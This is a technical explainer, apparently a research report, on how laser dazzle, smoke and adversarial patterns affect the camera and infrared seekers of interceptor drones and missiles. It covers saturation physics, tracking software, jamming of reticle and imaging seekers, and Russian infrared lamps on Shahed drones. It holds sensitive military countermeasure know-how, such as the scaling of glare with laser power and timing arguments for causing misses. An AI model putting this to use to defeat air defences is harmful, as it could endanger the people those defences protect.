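# Laser dazzle, smoke and adversarial patterns against the onboard vision of interceptor drones and missiles

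## How an interceptor sees its target

An interceptor is a drone or missile that approaches a flying target to destroy or capture it. In the last part of the flight, called terminal homing, many interceptors steer by a camera or an infrared sensor in the nose. The sensor and the processing behind it make up the seeker. Because these seekers rely on light, a bright source can swamp them, smoke can hide the target, and a suitably designed surface may mislead the software that interprets the images.

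Homing missiles have mattered in war since the end of the Second World War (Palumbo, 2010, *Guest Editor's Introduction*). Cheap interceptor drones are much newer. Ukraine built 100,000 of them in 2025, according to Butterworth-Hayes, who surveyed interceptor models worldwide for the website Unmanned Airspace. Their usual target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone with a propeller and a delta wing. Russia builds it as the Geran-2 and has since added faster, jet-powered Gerans.

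### From radar cue to collision

The first sensor in an interception is normally on the ground. Around Kyiv, radar stations and other detectors track an approaching drone, and command posts relay the information to the crews. The Kyiv Independent's field report *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (October 2026) describes machine-gunners who receive a drone's direction, altitude and distance but then have to find it themselves, because its actual position differs from the reported one.

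An interceptor drone has the same problem. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) puts the error of a typical ground radar cue at a few hundred metres, while the end of the flight needs accuracy of about a metre. Suppose the cue is 300 m off to one side and the drone points a camera with a 20-degree field of view at the cued spot. From 2 km away, the target is about 8.5 degrees off centre, near the edge of the picture. From 1 km away, it is about 17 degrees off centre and outside the picture, so a person or a program has to search for it.

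An interceptor flies out toward its target before it begins to search, a phase missile engineers call midcourse. Either a pilot using live video or software can fly this phase. Safronov (2026), in *SPYS Shahed Hunter Drone Upgraded, Reaches Speeds of Up to 500 km/h*, reports that the newest version of the Ukrainian SPYS interceptor takes off by itself, computes a probable meeting point from radar data on the target's speed and course, and flies there without the operator. Some short-range missiles skip midcourse because their seekers must acquire the target before launch and home on it for the whole flight.

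Once the target is in the picture, a person or a program has to pick it out (detection), and somebody may have to confirm that it is hostile. The software then follows it from frame to frame (tracking) while the interceptor steers by what it measures. Palumbo puts the start of terminal homing anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. This phase has to remove the error left by earlier ones. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) splits the error in the target's predicted position into components along and across the line from interceptor to target. The error across the line causes a miss unless the interceptor manoeuvres to remove it, while the error along the line only changes when the two meet.

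The acceptable miss distance depends on the weapon. An interceptor with a fragmentation warhead only has to pass within the warhead's lethal radius, while one that kills by collision has to hit the target.

### What the operator still does

Interceptors in service vary a good deal in how they divide the work between person and machine, and this determines whether a countermeasure has to fool the person, the machine's vision or both.

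ZIRKA, from the Ukrainian company NOCTIS, carries a trained vision model on a small onboard computer. Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026) reports that the model searches every video frame for the visual features of a Shahed and detects targets up to 1 km away. Once the operator confirms the target, the drone tracks it alone and the pilot adjusts only the closing speed. NV's *Скорость до 400 км/ч. Что известно о новом украинском дроне-перехватчике Zirka*, an infographic that draws on the manufacturer's data, lists acoustic and radio-frequency sensors as well as optical ones and puts the effectiveness of automatic guidance at up to 60% against highly manoeuvrable targets. It gives no test design for that figure, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

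F-Drones' LITAVR has a daytime camera and a thermal camera, and the pilot can switch between them in flight. *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a terminal guidance system that identifies the target and steers to impact while the pilot controls only speed. Deliveries to the military began in autumn 2025, and F-Drones is refitting its first-generation drones with the automatic guidance for free.

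The Latvian BLAZE interceptor, which Belgium began to deploy around the turn of 2026, finds its target using a radar cue, visible and infrared cameras, and computer vision. It locks on by itself but engages only after an operator confirms, according to Army Recognition's *Belgium Deploys Blaze Interceptors and Bolt Munitions to Counter Rising Drone Threat*. Its warhead bursts in the air, so it does not need a direct hit.

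By contrast, a pilot normally flies the Sting, one of the best-known Ukrainian interceptors, by hand through video goggles. The EurAsian Times' *Russia Unleashes Shahed-107! Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone “Stings” Brand New Iranian Kamikaze UAV* mentions that the Sting that made the kill had a thermal camera and that some models have AI-assisted targeting. At the other extreme, *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, announces a system that automates "95%" of the interception cycle and leaves the operator to select the target and give the order. The ministry does not explain what the percentage measures.

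Van Hamersveld and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that pilots still fly most interceptors by hand in the terminal phase. This is consistent with automatic guidance spreading quickly from a low base. The interceptor's vision is therefore often that of a tired pilot watching a compressed video feed. Glare and smoke hinder both pilots and neural networks, but a pattern computed to fool a network has no particular effect on a pilot.

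Some interceptors don't depend on a camera. The American DroneHunter F700 uses radar and tethered nets to capture small drones, according to Business Standard's picture survey *Power arcade* (2026).

### Bands, and why one lamp can be bright and invisible

A sensor responds to a limited range of wavelengths, called its band. Visible light runs from about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and near-infrared wavelengths are just longer than those of red light. Two thermal infrared bands matter here because they pass through the atmosphere: mid-wave, at roughly 3 to 5 micrometres, and long-wave, at roughly 8 to 14. Butterworth-Hayes lists interceptors that use each, including the Dutch Nightmare V3, which has a long-wave camera, and the Russian Kinzhal, which has a mid-wave seeker.

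Ordinary video cameras have silicon sensors, which detect a photon, or packet of light, only if it has enough energy to free an electron in the silicon. This takes about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, so silicon cannot detect wavelengths longer than about 1.1 micrometres. It can detect near-infrared light at 0.85 micrometres, which is invisible to the human eye, because each photon carries about 1.5 electronvolts. At 10 micrometres a photon carries only 0.12 electronvolts, too little to be detected. Many daylight cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared light to keep colours natural, but cameras for night use often have no such filter.

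A small long-wave camera works differently. Its pixels are usually tiny suspended plates that change their electrical resistance as incoming radiation warms them. In principle, any light the plates absorbed would warm them, but the lens is commonly made of germanium, which transmits long-wave radiation and blocks both visible light and the near-infrared that silicon records. A near-infrared lamp can therefore appear as a blinding spot in a silicon camera's picture but as a slightly warm object in a long-wave camera's.

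A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that the target itself emits. Objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly near 10 micrometres. Metal at 600 °C, roughly what to expect around a jet exhaust, peaks near 3.3 micrometres, in the mid-wave band. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026) reports that the drone veteran Serzh Marko argued on Ukrainian radio that this heat makes Russia's jet drones prime targets for infrared interceptors. The physics supports his argument, but the source is a radio interview, not a measurement. Cloud can also hide targets from thermal cameras, as it does for the crews the Kyiv Independent visited.

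### Saturation

A pixel in a silicon camera collects electrons during the exposure and can hold only a limited number. Once full, it is saturated and can't record any more light.

A saturated pixel loses information. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a pixel can hold at most 10,000 electrons. In one exposure, the sky behind a drone produces 6,000 electrons per pixel and the drone's darker body produces 3,000, so the drone stands out clearly. If a strong light adds 20,000 to every pixel in that part of the picture, the sky and drone pixels should read 26,000 and 23,000, but both read 10,000 because they are full. The difference of 3,000 that made the drone visible is lost, and no later processing can recover it from that frame.

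The camera can shorten its exposure. At a tenth of the exposure time, the two values become 2,600 and 2,300, and the drone can be distinguished again, though the contrast is much weaker and may be lost in noise. But the parts of the scene outside the glare fall to 600 and 300, which makes them darker and grainier. Dazzle is this temporary loss of image information caused by a bright source, without permanent damage. How far the loss spreads beyond the image of the source depends largely on how light scatters inside the optics, which the section on infrared missile seekers covers.

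### Nine pixels, then ninety-two

Take a camera with 640 pixels across a field of view of 20 degrees. Twenty degrees is 0.349 radians, so each pixel covers about 0.55 milliradians. A milliradian is the angle that one metre spans at a distance of one kilometre. A Shahed-sized drone with a wingspan of 2.5 m, viewed from straight behind at 500 m, spans 5 milliradians and fills about 9 pixels. At 50 m it spans 50 milliradians and fills about 92. (The exact geometry of a flat sensor gives 91 in the middle of the picture.)

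At nine pixels, the target is a smudge with a hint of wings, and by ninety-two it is recognizable as a drone, with fins and perhaps markings. Anything painted on the target therefore covers almost no pixels at long range, and the camera can resolve its fine detail only late in the approach.

The time an interceptor has to view its target on approach depends on the directions in which the two are flying. An interceptor chasing a 200 km/h drone at 300 km/h closes at 28 m/s and takes 16 seconds to get from 500 m to 50 m away. At 30 frames per second, its camera records nearly 500 frames in that time. If the two aircraft approach head-on at the same speeds, they cover the distance in a little over 3 seconds and the camera records fewer than 100 frames.

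A wider lens makes the search easier but makes the target appear smaller in the image. The camera of van Hamersveld and colleagues has 1,280 pixels across 60 degrees, and by their formula the same wingspan at 500 m would fill between 5 and 6 pixels. More pixels would help, but each frame would require more computing. *ISB-NMPC* (2026), a study of a camera-guided quadrotor, used a sensor 2,592 pixels wide behind an 82-degree lens, which gives the same 0.55 milliradians per pixel as the example above. Its software started in high-resolution modes while the target was small in the image and switched to a low-resolution mode as the target grew.

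### Detector, tracker and bounding box

An interceptor's steering relies on two kinds of software to process its images, a detector and a tracker. The detector, now usually a neural network trained on labelled images, looks for targets in a single frame. For each one it finds, it returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around the object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path and predicts where the next box should be.

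The centre of the box gives the target's direction, and the width of the box gives a rough distance if the true wingspan is known. The distance estimate is fragile because the target's apparent width changes with the angle of view. Van Hamersveld and colleagues let this width shrink to as little as 60% of the true wingspan in their simulation. A program that assumed the full wingspan would then place the target two-thirds further away than it is.

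A detector can perform badly even when nobody is interfering with it. In the same paper's simulation, the chance of detecting the target in any one frame falls with distance, from about 73% at 50 m to 40% at 150 m and 8% at 500 m. These figures are modelling assumptions, chosen to make the training hard enough, and the real detector may do better. Missed detections also come in clusters, because whatever causes a miss in one frame is still there in the next. The box can be wrong for a second or so, for instance enclosing the fuselage but not the wings. Every detection also arrives late, and if the interceptor has rotated in the meantime, the direction is off even if the box was perfect.

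To handle this, the team put a Kalman filter between the detector and the controller. The filter keeps a running estimate of the target's position and motion, and of how uncertain that estimate is. It predicts where the target will be, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. When detections stop, it keeps predicting and the uncertainty grows. The team also tried training the controller directly on the raw boxes, but this did not produce successful interceptions.

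### Steering by the line of sight

Homing guidance steers an interceptor so that the line of sight, the straight line from interceptor to target, keeps a constant direction in space while the distance shrinks. This puts the interceptor on a collision course. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions, because two ships will hit if one stays on the same compass bearing from the other as they get closer.

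The most common way to get there is proportional navigation. The interceptor turns at a rate proportional to the rotation of the line of sight:

turn rate = N × rotation rate of the line of sight

With N = 3, the interceptor turns by 3 degrees per second when the line of sight rotates by 1 degree per second. This deliberate overcorrection slows the rotation, which reduces the commanded turn rate, until the line of sight stops rotating and the interceptor flies straight. Palumbo and colleagues derive a closely related form, in which the sideways acceleration equals N times the closing speed times the rotation rate, and show that N must be greater than 2 for it to work.

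This rule has stayed in use for decades because it is simple. The first form doesn't need the distance to the target, which suits a camera, since a passive sensor measures direction and does not readily supply range. It does need a low-noise measurement of a small rotation. In the 640-pixel example, a rotation of 1 degree per second moves the target by about one pixel per frame, so a bounding box whose centre jitters by a pixel or two produces noise as large as the signal. This is another reason for the filter. The interceptor's own rotation also shifts the picture, so gyroscopes have to measure it and the computer has to subtract it.

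### Degraded, deceived, and missed

Interference with a seeker can degrade the image or make the software misinterpret it. Glare and smoke degrade the image, so the sensor records little or no information about the target. An adversarial pattern leaves the image sharp but causes the software to misread it. The designer computes the pattern by adjusting it repeatedly against a vision model until the model errs. Better optics or a second wavelength band may recover a degraded image, but they do little when the detector fails to recognise a drone in a clear one.

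Dazzling a sensor and manipulating a drone's autonomy also require different prior knowledge. A dazzling light must match the sensor's band and reach its lens, but it hardly matters which neural network processes the image. *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024) points out that manipulating a drone's autonomy requires a strong and precise technical understanding of how its autonomous features operate. It gives the example of small stickers that led a Tesla's autopilot to steer into the oncoming lane, which depended on a specific, limited angle of view.

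Spoiling a single frame with either kind of interference is not enough to make the interceptor miss. Suppose the seeker loses a target just as it starts to swerve sideways at half the acceleration of gravity, about 5 m/s², and the interceptor flies on by prediction. The target is 10 cm from its predicted position after 0.2 seconds, 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two, because the error grows with the square of the time. In their simulation, van Hamersveld and colleagues counted a pass within 3 m as an interception and gave up on a target only after four seconds without a detection. By those standards, the interceptor can tolerate a few blank frames, or even a one-second gap if enough flight time remains to correct the error. A two-second gap just before impact could cause a miss, since the 10 m error is well outside the 3 m limit.

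A confident but wrong bounding box can do more harm than no detection, because the tracking filter corrects its estimate towards the box. The wrong box still has to persist and pull the steering far enough off course for long enough to cause a miss.

An interceptor can miss even when its vision system identifies the target correctly in every frame. The Kyiv Independent met a Sting operator whose drones reach about 320 km/h, while some jet-powered Gerans fly at about 600 km/h. When an interceptor misses a drone that carries a lamp or an odd paint scheme, speed or weather could also explain the miss, and combat video rarely shows which was the cause.

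### Kinds of test

Published experiments differ in how much the attacker knows and in how much of the interceptor is present.

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's structure and learned weights, and often has its training data. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks this information and can at most feed the model images and observe its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, treats the two separately and covers transfer under its own heading. Transfer means that a pattern made for one model also works against another. White-box results show roughly the worst an attack can do, but black-box and transfer results are a better guide to how a weapon will perform in the field, because anyone painting a drone is unlikely to have the opposing interceptor's weights.

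Most tests of adversarial patterns run a detector over a fixed set of pictures and count the errors, so they miss the effects of steering. In a closed-loop test, the detector's output steers the vehicle and so changes the next image. An error can then get worse if a wrong turn pushes the target out of the field of view, or disappear if the interceptor flies on and a second later sees the target from an angle where the pattern no longer works.

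The question of whether fooling a detector changes what the vehicle does came up first in research on self-driving cars. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading attacks that make objects such as stop signs vanish from a detector's output. It ran them against four popular detectors connected to tracking, planning and control, and measured what the car did, such as whether it collided, rather than the share of frames the detector got wrong. It found that limitations in these attacks kept them from having much effect on the whole system. It then presented a new attack designed for the whole system, so the earlier attacks' weakness doesn't show that cars are safe.

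Interceptors have been flown in closed loop, but the flights in the open literature mostly test whether the guidance works at all. Van Hamersveld and colleagues intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing targets in real flight. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports outdoor interceptions of agile targets at up to 138 m, a distance at which the example camera would already show a Shahed 33 pixels wide. In *ISB-NMPC*, the interceptor pursued a target towed by a second quadrotor along an undulating path at about 5 m/s, far below the speed of any Shahed. The paper compares the detections made in flight with detections computed afterwards from the same recordings, and calls the comparison qualitative because the later detections are not independent ground truth. A test of dazzle or of a painted pattern would need an independent record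 of the target's position even more, since the interference may corrupt both sets of detections.

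## Laser dazzle against infrared missile seekers

Much of the published work on blinding seekers with light comes from efforts to protect military aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, which long predate camera-guided interceptor drones. Early jammers worked well because the seekers of the time did not form an image.

### One detector behind a spinning mask

Early heat-seeking missiles had a single infrared detector, which could measure the amount of infrared light coming through the lens at any moment but not its direction. Designers therefore put a spinning mask, called a reticle, in front of the detector. The reticle's pattern of clear and opaque areas chopped the target's light into pulses, and the timing of those pulses depended on where the target's image fell on the mask.

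A reticle might have opaque spokes on one half and an even grey on the other. Once per rotation, the spoked half sweeps across the aircraft's image and produces a burst of pulses. The burst comes a quarter-turn later when the aircraft is to the right of the missile's axis than when it is above it. EMSOpedia's *Directed Infrared Countermeasure (DIRCM)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare, describes how the missile's electronics use the phase of such a signal to find the target's direction and its amplitude to estimate how far the target lies from the centre of view.

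A steady lamp on the aircraft would only help this missile, because the mask would chop the lamp's light just as it chops the engine's. A jammer has to flicker. If the flicker resembles the signal that an aircraft somewhere else would produce, the detector receives both signals at once and the electronics have no way to separate them. Think of each signal as an arrow whose length is its strength and whose direction is its phase. Add a jamming arrow ten times as long as the target's and at right angles to it, and the sum points 84 degrees away from the true direction. The missile turns towards empty sky, and if it keeps turning, the aircraft drops out of its field of view. (In a real seeker the mask chops the jammer's light too, which the designer of the flicker has to allow for.)

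Older jammers, such as the American AN/ALQ-144 that entered service in the early 1980s, emitted flickering infrared light in all directions. A directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) concentrates this light in a laser beam that a small turret aims at the approaching missile. The laser must work in the seeker's band and outshine the aircraft's own heat, so a large transport needs a stronger laser than a small helicopter does.

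According to EMSOpedia, a missile is typically launched 2 to 5 km from the aircraft, and the whole engagement lasts 3 to 10 seconds. A warning sensor takes about 2 seconds to detect the missile. It then passes the direction to the turret, which turns, finds the missile in its own field of view, starts tracking it and switches on the laser, all in less than a second. That leaves about 7 seconds for jamming in a 10-second engagement and almost none in a 3-second one.

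### From one number to a picture

Newer missiles carry an imaging seeker, which has a grid of infrared pixels called a focal plane array. The American AIM-9X has an array of 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel views a small piece of the scene, and the seeker works out the target's direction from its position in the image. This kind of seeker has no mask whose rhythm a jammer could imitate, so a flickering laser on the aircraft appears as a flickering bright spot where the aircraft is.

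*The effectiveness of amplitude modulation on the laser dazzling of a mid-infrared imager* (Lewis, Struyve and colleagues, 2022) describes current DIRCM systems as highly effective against first- and second-generation seekers but less so against imaging seekers, which it places in the third and fourth generations. EMSOpedia counts the third generation among the reticle seekers that a DIRCM can handle. Generation numbers are therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to ask whether a missile has a reticle or an imaging array.

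Against an array, the obvious option left to the defender is to dazzle so many pixels that the picture becomes useless.

### How a point of light becomes a disc

A seeker's optics spread the light of a distant laser beyond the tiny spot a perfect lens would form, so the seeker can lose more than a pixel or two. Some of the light bends at the rim of the lens (diffraction), and some scatters from impurities in the glass and from microscopic roughness or dirt on the surfaces. The resulting pattern of brightness around a point of light is called the point spread function. Its faint outer part hardly matters in an ordinary scene, but a laser can be so bright that even this part exceeds what a pixel can record. Behind a typical camera lens, laser light far from the spot can be a hundred million times weaker than at its centre, while a typical camera sensor covers a range of only about a thousand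 to one in a single exposure.

Suppose the scattered light falls with the square of the angle θ from the laser:

E(θ) = k × P / θ²

Here P is the laser light entering the lens and k expresses how strongly the optics scatter. A pixel saturates wherever E exceeds its limit S, so the saturated area is a disc whose angular radius is

θₛ = √(k × P / S)

Doubling the disc's radius therefore takes four times the light. On an array of 128 by 128 pixels, a disc with a radius of 10 pixels covers about 2% of the picture. To reach the corners, about 90 pixels from the middle, the disc needs 82 times as much light.

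*Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* (Schleijpen, van den Heuvel et al., 2007) reports three experiments with mid-wave lasers. The results could be explained by an expression derived from the point spread function, regardless of how the camera read out its pixels. According to *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* (Wang, Xu et al., 2024), the 2007 team found that the radius of the saturated spot grew with the cube root of the light at low levels and close to the square root at higher ones. Where the cube root holds, doubling the radius takes eight times the light, compared with four times under a square root.

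Wang and colleagues describe the change between the two regimes as unexplained, but scattered light is a plausible cause. The diffraction rings of a round lens fade, on average, with the cube of the angle, so the disc's radius grows with the cube root of laser power. Light scattered by rough surfaces can fade more slowly, so it would dominate further out, and a stronger laser pushes the edge of the disc into that outer region.

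Very intense pulses do not follow the square law. A second paper with the same title, published in October 2007, reports a strongly non-linear response to short high-energy pulses. In *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024) removed the lens from a thermal imager to study the sensor itself. They found evidence that dazzle can weaken as both laser power and exposure time rise, and they say the imager enters a "self-protection regime". The abstract does not explain the mechanism, but the finding is a reason not to extend the square law to every laser.

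The scattering constant k matters at least as much as the exponent. Samples of zinc selenide, a common infrared lens material, differ by a factor of about ten thousand in how much light they scatter a few degrees off axis. Under the square law, the radius of the disc then differs by a factor of about a hundred. A manufacturer of expensive missiles can pay for finely polished surfaces, whereas a cheap interceptor drone may fly with a dusty, mass-produced lens, so results for one weapon don't apply to the other.

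### What is left around the glare

William Caplan, a consultant on infrared countermeasures, argued in a 2014 article for the optics society SPIE that dazzle will not protect an aircraft from an imaging seeker. *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming* bases this argument on the way scattered light fades.

Caplan notes that the saturated disc does not fill the field of view. If a wing tip or the tail sticks out past the edge of the disc, image processing can identify it as part of the target and continue tracking. Because the glare is nearly circular and an aircraft is not, even a simple measure of roundness can separate the two. Caplan illustrates this point with a picture from Tactical Technologies, a developer of countermeasure simulations. The picture shows that such tracking is plausible, but not how often it works.

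The formulas above suggest that whether the laser keeps the aircraft hidden as the missile closes in depends on which law applies. When the distance halves, the aircraft looks twice as wide and the seeker receives four times as much laser light. Under the square law, this doubles the radius of the disc, so a laser that hides the whole aircraft at 2 km still hides it at 1 km. Under the cube law, its radius grows by a factor of only 1.6, so the wing tips emerge from the glare during the approach. This calculation leaves out the atmosphere and assumes that the exposure time stays the same.

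Even when glare hides an aircraft completely, a seeker can steer towards the laser on board, a technique called home-on-jam. The glare is brightest at its centre and dims steadily outwards, so a program can follow the gradient to the laser. Caplan points out that an aircraft can't keep its beam on the seeker while leaving the seeker's field of view. The gradient would disappear only if the laser saturated every pixel.

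He calculated what that would take for an experimental seeker that NATO researchers built to stand in for a real one. At a range of 1 km, with a laser of the strength he expected aircraft to carry, the light scattered to the edge of the sensor was almost a hundred times too weak to saturate it. A seeker can also shorten its exposure. Cutting it from 3.8 milliseconds to 3 microseconds, both of which his calculation covered, raises the light needed for saturation by a factor of more than a thousand. The aircraft's own heat may be lost in the noise at such a short exposure, but a seeker in home-on-jam mode only has to detect the laser.

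A laser powerful enough to saturate the whole array would come close to permanently damaging it at the centre of the spot. Such a laser would be a weapon for destroying sensors rather than a dazzler, and it would need far more power than the jammers of 2014 had. Caplan mentions aircraft with a low heat signature as one alternative.

His remaining point is that an imaging seeker tracks its target with software, which the defender is unlikely to know and the missile's owner can change after the missile enters service. With a captured reticle missile, by contrast, an engineer could study the hardware and work out a flicker that defeated it. The unknown software is a good reason to doubt that success on the test bench will carry over to combat, but a weaker reason to think the missile will cope, because that software may also be poor. A home-on-jam mode, for example, has to select correctly between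 following the glare and following the aircraft's shape.

### Creating false targets

The Royal Military Academy in Brussels has worked on that weakness since 2022. Its project *Laser countermeasures to combat 'smart' infrared imaging guided threats* aims to find out by experiment what a laser beam in a thermal imager's own band must do to counter it. The project also aims to develop countermeasures against seekers with advanced artificial intelligence and machine-vision tracking.

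Lewis, Struyve and colleagues tested intermittent dazzle by directing a mid-wave laser at a mid-infrared array, using mirrors to combine the beam with a representative target so that the imager received both as if from far away. If the glare comes and goes, a tracker that follows the aircraft's shape in clear frames and the laser in dazzled ones has to keep switching methods. In their abstract, they conclude that intermittency "could improve" a DIRCM's effectiveness but give no figures. Caplan had already considered this kind of jamming in 2014 and argued that a seeker can counter it by running both methods at the same time.

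Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023) describe the later Brussels experiment in *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*. They accept that a simple dazzle spot reveals the laser's position, and propose deceiving the seeker with false targets instead of trying to hide the aircraft completely. They again used a mid-wave thermal imager as the sensor, projected silhouettes of aerial targets onto it where the laser spot fell, then varied the beam in space and time.

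To measure the effect they used template matching, an older tracking technique that needs no neural network. The program has a small reference picture of the target, the template, and slides it across each frame. At every position it calculates how well the two agree, usually as a normalized correlation:

N = Σ(G − Ḡ)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(G − Ḡ)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

G is the template's pixel values, S is the pixel values of the patch of the frame beneath it, and the bars mark averages. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated patch scores about 0. The program takes the position with the highest score as the target's location. A scale-invariant version, like the one in Brussels, also allows for changes in the target's apparent size, which matters because the target looks larger as the missile approaches.

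A four-pixel template with values 10, 20, 30 and 20 shows how saturation affects the score. If glare adds 100 to every pixel of the target, the values in the frame become 110, 120, 130 and 120, and N is still 1 because a uniform change in brightness does not affect the correlation. If the pixels saturate at 120, the values become 110, 120, 120 and 120, and N drops to 0.82. If they saturate at 110, all four values are the same and the frame has no pattern left to match.

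Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal applied several such metrics, varying the laser and the image. In their abstract, they call the approach promising, particularly with multiple targets and a changing beam, but they give no scores and don't state how far the tracker's aim moved. That distance matters because light from a laser on the aircraft reaches the seeker from the aircraft's direction. A false match a few pixels from the true one would still bring the missile close enough to explode. To cause a miss, the best match has to move far from the aircraft or jump around so much that the steering fails.

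### Matching scores under a pulsed laser

A Chinese study, *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), provides such figures for an uncooled long-wave camera with 400 by 300 pixels. This type of camera is closer to the thermal cameras on interceptor drones than to a missile's cooled mid-wave seeker. Its pixels take milliseconds to warm up and cool down, so it can't use one of the defences in Caplan's argument, which is to avoid the laser's heat by taking a much shorter exposure.

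The team's program reduced each frame to outlines with the Canny method, a standard way to find sharp changes in brightness. It then searched for the target's outline by template matching, scored by normalized correlation. The laser created many false edges, and recognition failed once the beam was strong enough. Zheng and colleagues counted recognition as failed when the best score was 0.467 or lower for a target near the laser spot, or 0.542 or lower for one farther away.

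The limits were chosen partly by looking at the pictures, which weakens them as a measure. A score of 0.50 counts as a failure in one position and a success in the other.

The farther target was about one and a half times as far from the spot as the nearer one, and making recognition fail there took nearly four times the laser power. The factor would be 2.4 under a square law and 3.7 under a cube law, so the result looks more like the cube-root regime in the 2007 measurements, but two positions judged partly by eye are not enough to determine the exponent. The paper attributes the difference to the beam weakening on its way to a more distant target, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition of the distance as the gap between the target and the centre of the laser.

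In a separate outdoor test, the laser went beyond dazzle and permanently blackened a quarter of one camera's picture. The rest still formed an image with lower contrast, and the team ran the same matching program on it. With more damage, the blind area spread until the camera stopped working.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the laser makes the tracking and recognition algorithm of an infrared guidance detector fail, and their evidence supports this for the algorithm they tested. It doesn't refute Caplan, because their program searched only for the target's outline and had no home-on-jam mode. In a missile with such a mode, the laser's position might be clearest in the frames where the outline disappeared.

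Results across this literature are difficult to compare. Hueber, Vincent and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis and quantification of laser-dazzling effects on IR focal plane arrays*, complained that researchers used such different criteria that nobody could correlate their results. The later experiments also use different measures, none of which can be converted into a miss distance: Schleijpen's team used the saturated area, the Brussels team used the similarity between templates and dazzled images, and Zheng's team used a score whose pass mark depends on the target's position.

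### Learned trackers

Template matching is a reasonable stand-in for an older missile's software, but a tracker based on a neural network may react differently to glare. If trained on pictures with glare, it might learn to recognise an aircraft from one wing. The tracker could also fail on patterns of light that would not affect a simpler program.

The recent work does not establish whether laser dazzle can make a learned infrared tracker lose its target. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gao and others that compares the features a neural network extracts from images before and after dazzling. This measures how much the laser has degraded the image, not whether a tracker loses its target. *Blinding the Infrared Tracker* (Fan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an infrared tracker, but it uses "heating-expanding perturbations" instead of a laser. The Royal Military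 Academy's list of project publications includes a 2025 paper on pulse coding for infrared lasers and another on how germanium, the lens material, degrades when it gets hot. It lists no test on a learned tracker, although such trackers are among the project's stated aims.

The nearest experiment with learned perception concerns autonomous vehicles. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a fixed laser attack that needs no continuous adjustment. The attack made object recognition less accurate and interfered with how the vehicle combines camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Basic image filters and colour analysis could detect attacks that left obvious traces, but subtler ones required methods that account for the scene's geometry. The researchers built a lightweight detector that combines both approaches.

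These results don't transfer directly to missiles, because a missile's seeker may record only one infrared band and so have no colours to analyse. But the detection part is relevant to Caplan's argument, because a program that reliably recognises laser glare could trigger a seeker's switch to home-on-jam, whether or not the neural network had lost the aircraft. An experiment that only counts the network's errors would not account for this fallback.

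### Seekers that stand still

None of these studies tested a moving seeker in a closed loop. Zheng's dazzle tests used a fixed camera, and the Brussels team combined laser and target on an optical bench. Schleijpen's team measured the effect of dazzle on a camera, not on a missile's steering. Caplan's argument relies on calculations and on images from other people's work.

A blinded missile may still hit if the aircraft moves too little during the blackout. If a transport aircraft turns gently, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², and a completely blinded missile steers by prediction, the aircraft is 1 m from its predicted position after one second, 9 m after three seconds and 36 m after six. A large transport can be more than 30 m across, so a blackout that covers only the last second or two may not prevent a hit. To cause a miss, the blackout would have to begin early and continue almost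 until impact, but the laser has only about 7 seconds even in the longest engagement that EMSOpedia describes.

A false target can act much faster because the missile uses its own manoeuvring power to steer away. If the missile turns towards the false target at ten times the acceleration of gravity, it is 49 m off course after one second. This is the best argument for the Brussels approach, but it requires the false match to last for that second. In that time the missile covers several hundred metres, the aircraft grows in the picture, the glare changes shape and the seeker's rotation shifts everything across the array. A pattern of light that produces a false match in a still frame may no longer do so a few frames later.

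## Infrared lamps on Russian Geran drones

On 2 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", published a photograph of a Shahed-type drone with a device he had never seen on one. He called it an infrared spotlight "to dazzle anti-aircraft drones and aircraft". It is far cheaper than the laser jammers that protect aircraft worth millions, and Russia expects to lose the drones that carry it. Most of what other outlets wrote over the next few days relied on his photograph and comments.

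### One photograph, then several wrecks

The picture is a close-up of part of the drone's wing and tail with a small square module on it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Infrared spotlight detected on Russian Shahed drone, likely to evade Ukrainian interceptors*. Beskrestnov may not have found the drone himself, since Zaxid.net's *Росіяни оснастили «шахед» прожектором для засліплення українських пілотів* credits Ukraine's air defence with the discovery. According to dev.ua's *Military expert Serhiy Flesh reported that a possible IR searchlight against anti-aircraft drones*, he noticed the module in a picture taken while filming a drone with a top-view camera. He also asks people who inspect wrecks to send him anything unusual.

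A photograph like this can show that a module exists and where it is mounted, but not its wavelength, its brightness or what switches it on. Militarnyi's *Russians Equipped Shahed with Infrared Searchlight to Blind Ukrainian Pilots* infers from the module's appearance that it contains powerful infrared LEDs. That is probably right, but dev.ua treats even the lamp's purpose as an assumption that needs confirming.

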